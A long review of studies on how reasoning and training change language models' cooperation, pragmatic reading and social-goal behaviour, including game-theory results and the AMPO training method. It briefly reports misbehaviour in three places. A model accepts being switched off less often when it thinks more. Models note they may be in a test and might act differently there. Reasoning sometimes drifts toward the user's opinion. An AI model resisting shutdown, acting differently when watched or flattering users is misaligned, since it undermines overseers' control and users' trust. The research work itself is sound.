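Rand, Greene and Nowak's experiment on generosity used a public goods game, in which the organiser doubles a shared pot and splits it equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. Suppose four players each start with 100 points and choose at the same time whether to keep them or contribute them all. If everybody contributes, the pot grows from 400 to 800 and each player ends up with 200, compared with 100 if nobody contributes.

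If a player's three partners all contribute, the player gets 200 points by contributing too, or 250 by keeping the original 100 and receiving a quarter of the 600-point pot. If the partners all keep their points, the player gets 50 by contributing and 100 by keeping. Keeping therefore always earns the individual 50 points more, but it leaves each of the other three players with 50 fewer. If everybody keeps their points, the group ends up with half as much as if everybody contributes. Taking a share of the pot without paying into it is called free-riding.

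### What reasoning did to giving

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play one round of this game 100 times in each of several conditions. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop appeared with only five or six steps. Asking the model to review its first answer also reduced contributions by 57.7%.

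The title echoes Rand, Greene and Nowak's, but the parallel with people is weak, because the large replication did not support their result.

Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models on six games. In the dictator game, a model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between keeping 100 points and giving them to the other, who receives double. The remaining three games test whether a model will give something up to punish selfishness. In one, the model sees one participant take points from another and can spend six points to remove 30 from the taker.

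| Models (without → with reasoning) | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Punished the taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 95% → 100% |
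| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off → on) | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B (off → on) | 50.0% → 9.9% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 100% → 59% |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair and every cooperation game. Only the Claude and Qwen rows compare the same weights with and without thinking. Thinking eliminated Qwen's contributions to the public good but barely reduced Claude's.

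The results on punishment are less consistent. All five reasoning versions punished less often when a partner had taken their gift and given nothing back, but two of them punished slightly more often when the victim was somebody else. Li and Shirado count punishment as a service to the group because it discourages free-riding, but a model that doesn't punish an offence might just be forgiving.

The researchers also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals are consistent with counting only the points a group gained beyond those it was given, for a maximum of 4,000. Each additional o1 player lowered the group's earnings.

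In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners at first, because it shared in what GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less and less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%, although o1 became slightly more generous. Li and Shirado conclude that, because of o1's free-riding, even o1 earned less than the members of an all-GPT-4o group.

### Groups that could punish and reward

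People often sustain cooperation by rewarding those who contribute and punishing those who don't. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and at the start of each round every copy chose to join either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. Each player had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into their group's pot. The researchers multiplied each pot by 1.6 and split it among the group's members. Players in the first group could then spend one token to give another player one token or take three away.

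Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4. The researchers counted contributing five tokens or fewer as free-riding, which o1-mini did 69% of the time and the four ordinary models never did. It also chose the group with punishments and rewards only 28% of the time, while Llama almost always chose it. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that without punishments and rewards, the best way to maximise its own gain was to contribute nothing.

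The study's title overstates the case against reasoning, because o3-mini behaved differently. At medium effort it never free-rode and always chose the group with punishments and rewards. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure is unreliable because it comes from a single run in which nearly 30% of choices were free-riding. Still, this is the study's only comparison of one model with different amounts of thinking, and it provides no evidence that more thinking lowered the average contribution.

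More generous contributions didn't increase o3-mini's earnings. At high effort it earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, punished or rewarded. This is probably because its copies spent more of their tokens punishing each other.

### Is keeping the points a mistake?

A model that keeps its points in the public goods game may have solved it correctly, but only if its goal is to maximize its own earnings. The prompts in these two studies didn't set a goal. Li and Shirado's prompt explained the payoffs and described the preferable strategy as uncertain, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal.

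The models had to choose an objective themselves. In one five-step answer, GPT-4o began by clarifying the objective and ended by maximising its self-interest. As with "Some boys play", more than one reading was permissible. Thinking moved most models towards the reading of that sentence a logician would choose, and here it moved them towards the self-interested answer that is standard in economics textbooks.

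How generous a model should be also depends on whose money it is spending. An assistant that buys supplies for a small firm shouldn't give away the firm's money just because strangers would benefit. The games don't specify whether the model is playing for itself, for a user or for all the players.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by stating a goal. The researchers told seven open models to aim for their own long-term reward and said that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. Under these conditions, even selfish players do better if they can keep cooperation going. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, and ran the games with and without written reasoning.

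Reasoning often made cooperation collapse when the models could see 80 past rounds. In the game where reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most, the rate fell from 100% to 6.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra space to list past betrayals, which made retaliation easier to justify. However, they picked out the worst game for each model, and in the other three games Llama cooperated every time even when it reasoned.

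The content of the reasoning mattered too. The team fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation in the public goods game. Its cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%, and it also rose in three games not in the training data. Since 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, the gains may come as much from learning to choose cooperation as from learning to think ahead.

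*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, which self-interest also can't explain. It counts 373 uses of words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" in the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3. This suggests that o3 treated a shared task as a bargaining problem, but without a comparison to runs with less thinking, we can't tell whether thinking was the cause.

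Like the human experiments, these studies don't measure tact, because players in most of the games can't talk to each other.

### Later models

The large losses come mainly from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and later tests have not found a general decline. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Turning thinking on changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. They may understate the effect of thinking, though, because the models still wrote out reasoning in their replies when thinking was off.

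Differences between developers were much larger. Among the models that faced the same fixed opponents, cooperation ranged from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also fell across generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose across generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. Both companies were building more reasoning into their models during this period, so reasoning alone can't explain changes in opposite directions.

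de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared three older chat models with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The newer models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time, while the older ones ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. As the researchers acknowledge, the two groups differ in much more than reasoning.

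In a "harmony game", where each player scores higher by cooperating whatever the other does, the newer models cooperated every time and the older models only about 60% of the time. When the older models didn't cooperate, it was often because they were trying to match a partner's behaviour. So some failures to cooperate come from misunderstanding the payoffs, which better reasoning can fix. Even with their thinking reduced, the newer models did better than the older ones, which suggests that training accounts for part of the improvement.

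Training can also reduce cooperation. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages of training. In a public goods game where each player got back half of what they contributed, the base models cooperated 57.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 35.4% after fine-tuning on examples and stayed almost the same after the final stage. The researchers prompted every version to give a rationale before choosing, so the presence of written reasoning doesn't explain the drop.

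However, the fully trained models may seem less generous than the base models partly because they understand the game better. The base models contributed almost as often when a contribution returned 40% to the giver as when it returned 80%, so they may have mostly ignored the payoffs. The fully trained models contributed less as giving became more expensive.

### Understanding and disposition

A game can show what a model does after it reads a situation correctly. The three newer models in the study by de Melo and colleagues all played the harmony game perfectly, and their explanations often included accurate calculations of the payoffs. But they behaved differently in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected (took the selfish option). Gemini always cooperated if the partner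 had a good reputation.

A test that asked these models what their partner wanted would probably have missed this difference. Affonso found much the same pattern on a larger scale. The 25 models scored similarly on coordination and strategic depth but cooperated at very different rates, so we can predict little about how a model will treat a partner from how capable it is.

One game isn't enough to show how cooperative a model is in general, though. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, even though Gemini 3 had often cooperated to the end in the other study. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 56% in both rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied the usual strategic argument for defecting at the end.

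Reading the trace won't always settle such questions. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a model whose choices depended on who it was dealing with, although its chain of thought didn't clearly give that as a reason. The study also found that models sometimes write that they may be in a test. A model that suspects this might be more generous with imaginary points than with a user's money.

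## Is the harm caused by the thinking, the training or the test?

All three contribute, to a degree that depends on the skill. Thinking itself makes many models read "some" and "or" more literally. Training probably accounts for most of the differences between models in tone and cooperation, and the test methods may account for much of the apparent loss on nested beliefs.

### What each design can show

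The simplest design compares a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason, such as o3 with GPT-4o. This can help a user choose between them, but it can't show that thinking caused any difference in their results, because the models also differ in their data and training. Even models from one family can be trained differently. Kou and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models up to 14B learned from larger models, while the 32B model went through the full sequence of reasoning training. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score on nested beliefs and raised Qwen3-32B's. The larger model may have gained because it is more capable, or because its developers trained it differently.

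Researchers can instead prompt one model to reason before it answers, which keeps the weights the same. But an ordinary chat model writes the reasoning into its reply, where it may cause errors in automatic scoring or a judge may dislike it. With a reasoning model, the prompt only adds to thinking that would happen anyway. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, which tests whether models think too much or too little, a "think step by step" prompt lengthened Qwen3's thinking on easy questions by about 10% and barely changed its accuracy.

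Switching one model's thinking mode on and off avoids most of these problems, but a small change in the average score can hide many changed answers. On the fourth-order belief questions in Gong's study, Qwen3-32B got 107 right with thinking and 97 without. It got only 58 right in both modes, so turning thinking on gained 49 right answers and lost 39. Some of those answers might have changed anyway if the questions had been worded slightly differently, so we can't attribute all 39 losses to thinking.

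The switch also doesn't show which part of the trace changed the answer. To find out, researchers cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. Kou and colleagues found that including Qwen3's standard phrase for ending the thinking made little difference. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, everyday readings of "some" fell by 21.8 points with the phrase and 24.4 without it. Still, a forced answer may not be one the model would have given on its own.

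### Why long answers fail more often even when thinking helps

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A model spends 500 tokens of thinking on each easy question and gets 90% right. It spends 2,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 50% right. Without thinking, it would still get 90% of the easy questions right, but only 40% of the hard ones. Thinking therefore raises its total from 130 right answers to 140.

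The long answers are wrong more often because the model writes them for harder questions. The model gets 90% of the short answers right and 50% of the long ones, and 50 of the 60 wrong answers are long. Wrong answers average 1,750 tokens and right ones about 1,040. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that thinking is harmful, cap it at 500 tokens and lose up to ten right answers.

Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly very long. That finding is open to this objection because their breakdown shows that long, wrong answers became more common as the questions became more deeply nested.

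One way to hold difficulty constant is to compare several answers to the same question. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question five times, ranked the answers by length, and compared accuracy at each rank. Even then, length may be a result of mistakes rather than their cause, because a model that makes a mistake early may write more as it tries to resolve the contradictions that follow.

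Removing the suspected cause is a stronger test. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied a very small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Its wrong answers contained twice as many words like "wait", "hmm" and "however" as its right ones. When the researchers blocked these words on a set of mathematics problems, the model wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens per answer, and the share of its failures that came from endless rechecking or running out of space fell from 86% to 37%. But its accuracy barely changed, so it must have failed most of the same questions in some other way, and its hesitation was mainly a sign that it was struggling.

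### Five explanations and what they predict

When a model does worse with thinking on, there are at least five possible reasons. They can operate together, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Putting things into words crowds out pattern recognition | The harm is greatest for skills that are hard to describe. Worked examples reduce it, and meaningless filler doesn't cause it. |
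| The model reaches a good answer and then second-guesses it | A little thinking does no harm or helps, and a lot does harm. Answers from early in the trace are better than final ones. |
| Training on problems with checkable answers makes strict logic the default | The model is too literal even with thinking off. A copy without that training is not. |
| The style of the trace leaks into the reply | Replies sound stiffer, but the model understands people as well as before. |
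| The test or the automatic judge creates the effect | The loss shrinks or reverses with another question format, a higher token limit or human judges. |

A sixth possibility, that long thinking simply confuses models, has little support. *OptimalThinkingBench* includes 1,327 easy questions on 72 subjects, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre. It used a language model to write the questions and answers, and kept a question only if the same model then gave the matching answer eight times out of eight. Qwen3 models averaged roughly 750 to 950 tokens of thinking on questions this easy, yet thinking changed their average accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.7 points, depending on the model. The worst result for any one type of answer was a loss of 1.1 points. On the full set of easy questions, which also includes simple mathematics, most of these models scored about 96% without thinking,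 so their scores could have fallen much further than they could have risen.

This is reassuring about facts but less so about conversation, because the selection process was designed to remove ambiguous questions, and reading intent matters most when the wording allows more than one answer. One ambiguous question seems to have remained, which asks for the layer in the atmosphere that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In one trace, a model recalled the ozone layer, then argued that it is only a region within the stratosphere, and answered "the stratosphere". Almost anyone who asks this question wants to hear "the ozone layer". The example shows a model second-guessing its way into an overly literal reading, but the researchers chose it to illustrate overthinking, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

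### Tasks on which more thinking does harm

Gema and colleagues also found no general harm on standard arithmetic tests, so they built tasks designed to expose harm. In one, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and must work out how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with no thinking, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its thinking grew longer. When the question contained five distracting statements, about 70% of DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers were right, compared with 30% of its longest.

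In the traces, models try to use every detail in the question. Gema and colleagues note that this can be a good habit. A cooperative listener does the same, since people don't usually mention a probability for no reason. The models go wrong when they keep looking for a use for the probability even though the question plainly doesn't need it.

In another task, closer to the human experiments, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as how long they studied and slept. In the real data, grades had a correlation of 0.73 with hours of study and almost none with sleep. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with study and 0.30 with sleep. With the largest thinking budget, the correlations were 0.22 with study and 0.57 with sleep. Thinking led the model to a plausible theory that was wrong for these students. Something similar may have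 happened to Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters when they had to give reasons. When the researchers gave the model 16 examples of real students with their grades, more thinking did almost no damage.

This supports the idea that reasoning can replace a better hunch. But the differences between models suggest that training also plays a part. OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distracting numbers about fruit. It did worse when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as one that mentions the odds of a shared birthday in a room and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding distractions to these questions improved its accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. Claude made a similar mistake when it took de Haan's story about the flower in plain view for a standard false-belief test.

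The models also differed on questions about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with little or no thinking and 47% with a lot. For o3, acceptance rose from 72% to 76%. On most of the other safety questions, the amount of thinking made no clear difference. If thinking affected character in the same way regardless of training, these models should have moved in the same direction. The tasks are artificial and the models date from 2025, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

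### Leaving a right answer behind

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, provide the most direct evidence of second-guessing. They divided each trace into steps, forced the model to answer after every step, and counted how often it was right at some point but wrong at the end. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 got 37.0% right without thinking and 55.8% with it. On another 22.1%, it had the right answer at some step but ended with a wrong one. Stopping it at the right moment every time would have raised its score to 77.9%.

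That last figure is a ceiling that no real system could reach this way, because finding the right moment requires the answer key. Luck may also have raised it. GPQA questions are multiple-choice and Qwen3's traces averaged about 125 steps, so a model that keeps changing its answer may pick the right option by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with pictures, models abandoned right answers more often on questions without options, where lucky guesses are less likely (a rate of 0.24, compared with 0.11 on questions with options). This is a good reply, although the questions without options may also have been harder.

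The researchers also measured how likely a model was to still be right as it kept reasoning after first reaching the right answer. The probability fell to about 20% after 100 more steps. Hard questions probably explain part of this fall, because a model is more likely to write another 100 steps on them.

When the researchers ended the thinking as soon as the answer had stayed the same for five steps, average accuracy on the picture tests fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, so the later steps must have corrected more answers than they spoiled. Hu and colleagues also describe research in which models rarely changed an answer when they rechecked it. The two findings can both be true if some of the right answers that Caldarella's team forced the models to give were ones the models would never have written down on their own.

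### What training contributes

The idea that training on problems with checkable answers makes models more literal fits OLMo-2, an older model, better than it fits OLMo-3 or Tülu-3. The rate at which OLMo-2 read "some" in its everyday sense fell from 37.2% to 24.4% during reinforcement learning on such problems, its largest drop. But when developers applied reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks directly to OLMo-3's base model, its rate rose from 75.6% to 94.9%.

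Fine-tuning on written examples may matter more. Hu and colleagues' survey describes studies in which fine-tuning made models worse at tasks unlike the examples, and later reinforcement learning repaired part of the damage. Fine-tuning also made OLMo-3 worse, but reinforcement learning then made it more literal instead of repairing the damage.

### Which explanation fits each skill

In smaller Qwen3 models, everyday readings of "some" and "or" become more common early in the reasoning and less common later, which fits second-guessing. Second-guessing doesn't explain why the later reasoning favours strict logic over conversational meaning, but training might. The wording of the questions adds to some of the shifts, though Kou and colleagues found the same drop in German and Chinese translations. Researchers could separate these causes by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same questions,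 one with traces in which each question is settled by strict definition and the other with traces in which it is settled by what the speaker probably meant. If both copies became more literal when they thought, the likelier cause would be thinking itself, and if only the first did, it would be the content of the traces.

The test is the most likely cause of the harm on nested-belief questions, because of its token limit and long lists of options. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, each irrelevant option lengthened Qwen3's thinking by about 42 tokens, and Gong's questions could have 15 options. A rerun should raise the token limit, count unfinished answers separately, and include every question both with and without options.

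The small losses on questions about intentions have no well-supported explanation. Second-guessing is a plausible cause, since Claude considered that the father in the flour story was being sarcastic and then dismissed the idea. Researchers could test this by cutting the traces short on many such questions and checking whether the right intention usually comes first.

When models had to identify a writer's feelings, thinking mostly helped them choose among descriptions but often made them worse at finding the writer's exact word. This result and the benefit of worked examples both fit the idea that analysis displaces pattern recognition. Researchers could replace the reasoning with filler of the same length, as Zhang did with pictures. If only real reasoning lowered the score, the harm would come from its content.

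Training best explains the differences in tone, because switching thinking on usually changes tone very little. The style of the trace may still affect the style of the reply. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of one trace that make the same points in the same order, one written like a report and the other like a note to a friend. People would then rate the replies without seeing the traces.

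Comparing two copies of one model, only one of them trained on reasoning problems, could separate the effects of training and thinking on tone. Suppose people rate the tone of each copy out of ten, with thinking on and off. If the copy with reasoning training scores 6 in both modes and the other scores 8 in both, training lowered the score. If both copies score 8 without thinking and 6 with it, thinking lowered the score. If only the copy with reasoning training scores lower when it thinks, the cause is how training taught it to think.

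When a model comforts people, what it has learned to think about seems to matter most, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because it was measured with simulated users and AI judges. Sycophancy is different, because reasoning sometimes gradually moved a model towards the user's opinion. Researchers could take reasoning the model wrote before the user gave an opinion and insert it after the user has given one. If the model then kept its original answer, that would show that reasoning about the user's opinion had caused the change.

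In the cooperation games, the main problem is that many prompts didn't give the model a goal. Training probably explains why models from different developers chose such different goals. A better experiment would tell the model whose points it is playing with and whether to maximise its own total or the group's. If thinking reduced contributions under the first goal and raised them under the second, the earlier losses would reflect the goal the models had assumed.

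## Can a model learn when and how to think about people?

A small model can learn when and how to think about people, at least when success means reaching a goal in conversation. Remedies such as Slow-to-Fast and answering from early in the trace only shorten reasoning, but training can also change what a model thinks about, as RLVER did for comforting people. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide before each reply how much to think.

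### Conversations with private goals

They tested their models in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), where two models play characters who each have a goal hidden from the other. In one scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100. The seller wants at least $90, and the buyer wants to pay $80. The characters take turns, up to 20 in all, and can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave. Other scenarios involve sharing a blanket or asking a partner to stop texting during a video call. Five pairs of characters play each of the 90 scenarios, for a total of 450 conversations.

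A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions. The main one, scored from 0 to 10, is how fully the character achieved their goal. The others cover the relationship, money, new knowledge, believability, secrets and social rules. When GPT-4 was the judge, its scores for models agreed fairly well with human scores on goals (a correlation of 0.71), less well on relationships (0.56) and poorly on social rules (0.33).

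Zhou and colleagues also identified the tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. On these, people talking to each other scored 6.15 for reaching their goals, while GPT-4 talking to people scored 4.85. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8, partly because GPT-4 kept rephrasing what the other person had said before answering. It also bargained badly. When its target price was $454, it sometimes opened with that offer, so any concession would put it over the target. In a comparable case, a person opened at $400.

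### How reasoning models did

Wang and colleagues first tested existing models on the hard set, which in later studies has 14 scenarios and 70 conversations. GPT-4o was the judge. The table shows each model's goal scores when it talked to a copy of itself and when it talked to GPT-4o.

| Model | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| o1 | 5.69 | 6.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.34 | 6.69 |
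| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.86 | 6.20 |

Both reasoning models did worse than the ordinary model from the same company. But o1's deficit was 1.28 points when it talked to another copy of itself and only 0.32 when it talked to GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues had found that a weak partner lowers the other player's score too, so the two copies of o1 may have lowered each other's scores. R1 trailed V3 by about half a point with either partner. Each reasoning model also differs in training from the ordinary model it was compared with.

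*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such scores that social intelligence requires different abilities from analytical reasoning. Its scores for these four models match Wang's to the second decimal, so they are probably the same measurements and not an independent confirmation.

Wang and colleagues also read traces from R1 and another open reasoning model, QwQ. In one, QwQ had offered to buy two phones and went back and forth over whether its $454 target was for one phone or both. In another, R1 was trying to buy a table for $30, noticed that its offers had risen from $30 to $40, and couldn't decide what to do. Neither model thought much about the other party in these traces. The researchers chose them to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

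### Four ways to think

The researchers designed four modes of thinking, loosely based on a theory of how the brain controls behaviour at different levels of abstraction:

- **Immediate reply.** The model answers without thinking.
- **Intent.** It works out what the other person wants, chooses a suitable style and drafts a reply.
- **Strategy.** It also reviews the conversation and its own goal, considers whether the two sides' goals conflict, and picks a strategy.
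- **Simulation.** It proposes several strategies, predicts how each would turn out, and combines the best parts.

They first fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 4,000 examples of these modes written by a larger model. Each example began with a marker naming its mode, so the small models learned to choose a mode first.

The models then learned which mode to choose through reinforcement learning. Each model saw a conversation in progress and wrote 16 possible next replies, and a judge (Qwen2.5-72B) estimated how close the character was to its goal before and after each one. The reward depended on how much of the possible progress the reply made. A reply that raises the estimate from 4 to 7 gains three of the six points still available and gets a reward of 0.75. A reply that leaves the estimate unchanged gets 0.5, and one that lowers it from 4 to 2 gets 0.25.

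The researchers multiplied this reward by a factor based on the length of the spoken reply, not counting the thinking. Replies of up to 175 tokens kept the full reward, and those of 325 or more got none. Without this factor, the models became long-winded and reached their goals less often.

The ordinary algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply's reward with the average for all the replies. The result is the reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Wang and colleagues' version, AMPO, adds a second advantage that compares the average rewards of the modes:

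*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / *s* + (mode's average reward − mean of the mode averages) / *s*ₘ

Here *r* is the reply's reward, *s* is the standard deviation of all the rewards and *s*ₘ is the standard deviation of the mode averages. For example, suppose the model writes only four replies, two immediately, with an average reward of 0.6, and two after simulation, with an average of 0.8.

| Mode | Reward | Advantage of the reply | Advantage of the mode | Total |
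|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.5 | −1.41 | −1 | −2.41 |
| Immediate | 0.7 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Simulation | 0.7 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Simulation | 0.9 | +1.41 | +1 | +2.41 |

Two of these replies received a reward of 0.7. GRPO would treat them the same, but AMPO discourages the immediate reply and encourages the simulated one, because simulation worked better in this situation.

If every reply earns the same reward, AMPO compares the average length of replies in each mode instead. For example, if all four replies earn 0.8, and the immediate ones average 100 tokens while the simulated ones average 900, the immediate replies get an advantage of +0.76 and the simulated ones −0.76. The model therefore learns not to think when thinking doesn't improve the reward. According to the published formula, this applies only to exact ties, so a simulated reply that scored very slightly higher would still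 get the larger advantage, however many more tokens it used.

### What the models learned

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hard set when it talks to a copy of itself. The average covers all seven dimensions, and the token counts include thinking.

| Training | Goal | Average | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.21 | 3.01 | not reported |
| Immediate reply only | 7.08 | 3.40 | 101 |
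| Intent only | 7.28 | 2.80 | 572 |
| Strategy only | 7.43 | 3.12 | 736 |
| Simulation only | 7.62 | 3.31 | 972 |
| Free-form thinking, GRPO | 7.32 | 3.16 | 866 |
| Four modes, GRPO | 7.44 | 3.41 | 905 |
| Four modes, AMPO | 7.85 | 3.54 | 647 |

After the researchers trained the model for the task, deeper thinking helped it reach its goals. The model did best when it chose among the modes, which also used a third fewer tokens than always simulating. When trained with GRPO, the model simulated almost every time, even when an immediate reply would have been enough.

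With AMPO, the model thought hardest at the start of a conversation. Simulation accounted for 53% of turns 1 to 4 and then dropped sharply, while immediate replies made up half of turns 14 to 20. The model also used deeper modes most when neither side had reached its goal, and lighter modes most when both had. This pattern depended on the mix of training examples. When the researchers trained only on later parts of conversations, the model almost stopped thinking, and its goal score fell to 7.12.

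A model that always replied immediately had an average score of 3.40, higher than a model restricted to any one of the thinking modes. The thinking models scored higher on achieving their goals, so they must have lost points elsewhere, perhaps on relationships or believability, but the published comparison doesn't break the average down. Only AMPO clearly beat the immediate replies on both the goal score and the average.

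### Reaching a goal and being tactful

The reward in this training measures progress towards the model's own goal. It doesn't directly measure the other person's feelings, so a pushy buyer who got the chair for $80 could receive the same reward as a gracious one.

One published conversation shows the difference. Samuel wants to help his friend Ethan, who can't pay his bills. Ethan privately wants to keep his pride if Samuel offers money. The trained model, playing Samuel, opens by thanking Ethan for confiding in him, although Ethan hasn't spoken yet. It then proposes a budget, assistance programmes and a loan. Two turns later it simulates two strategies, offers to introduce Ethan to people in catering, and ends with "Keep shining, my friend!" The introductions are a good idea, since they could let Ethan earn the money himself. But few men would talk like this to a friend in a coffee shop,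 and a proud friend might well find it condescending.

Some evidence suggests that the training didn't simply make models selfish. On a separate buying and selling test, Qwen's profit rose from 11.9 to 17.9, while the total for both sides rose from 13.9 to 24.0, so its partner gained too. Three people who didn't know which model was which also preferred AMPO's conversations to those of three other trained models on goals, relationships and material benefits. That comparison didn't include the model that always replied immediately, so it doesn't show whether thinking made the conversations more pleasant.

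The choice of judge is also a problem. AMPO still beat GRPO when Claude Sonnet 4 or a Llama model replaced GPT-4o as judge, but the scores themselves can change a lot. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) describes a model trained on a reward that combines several dimensions. In Feng and colleagues' table, it scores 8.31 for goals on the full set, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the published model in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, with a small Qwen model as partner and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge. It scored 4.79.

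Gong and colleagues' results also show that the model best at reaching its goals isn't necessarily the best at relationships. Their method had the highest goal score, 5.61, compared with 5.28 for an earlier method. But the earlier method scored higher for relationships, with 1.49 compared with 0.82 on a scale from −5 to 5.

### Doing the thinking somewhere else

Training may reduce a model's need to think before each reply. Gong and colleagues trained a small model with thinking switched off. After it wrote a reply, a larger model suggested two revisions, one that said the same thing more briefly and one that could change the approach, for instance by accepting a limit the conversation partner had stated. The researchers simulated the partner's response to each version and used the most promising revision to guide training. The small model's goal score rose from 4.33 to 5.61, and it used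 slightly fewer words.

SAVOIR also has no thinking modes. Feng and colleagues simulated how conversations would continue with different combinations of a model's remarks left in or out, and rewarded each remark for its average contribution. When talking with itself in the hard conversations, their model, built on the same Qwen2.5-7B, scored 7.93 for goals and 3.97 on average, against AMPO's 7.85 and 3.54. With GPT-4o as the partner, AMPO scored higher on goals, 7.50 to 7.18. Better feedback on individual remarks therefore seems to help about as much as learning when to think.

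Another option is to let the model think but hide the thinking from the stage that writes the reply. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) had a model think and choose a strategy, then write its reply from the strategy alone. After training, it scored 7.65 with GPT-4o as its partner, slightly above AMPO. This design should also limit how much the trace's style affects the reply, but the researchers didn't test that separately.

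### Thinking in character

All these methods treat conversation as something to plan. *Thinking in Character* instead describes role-aware reasoning, which makes the model's thinking sound like the character it is playing. This was meant to prevent the attention diversion and style drift that Feng, Dou and Kong had blamed for poor role-play.

In the first stage of training, a small model, Llama-3-8B, learns to imitate reasoning traces from a larger model that thinks in the first person as a character. The larger model works through the character's feelings, then their experience and opinions, then what they want, before deciding what to say. The second stage uses pairs of traces for the same scene, one in a suitable style and one in an unsuitable style, and trains the small model to produce traces more like the suitable one. A factual style suits a scene that calls for analysis, and a more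 vivid, personal style suits an emotional scene.

The researchers compared this with a model that had learned from ordinary reasoning traces. They also tested that model with its thinking suppressed, with a short fixed trace, and with its thinking prolonged by inserting words like "wait" whenever it would have stopped. CharacterBench scores written replies with an automatic judge, and SocialBench uses multiple-choice questions.

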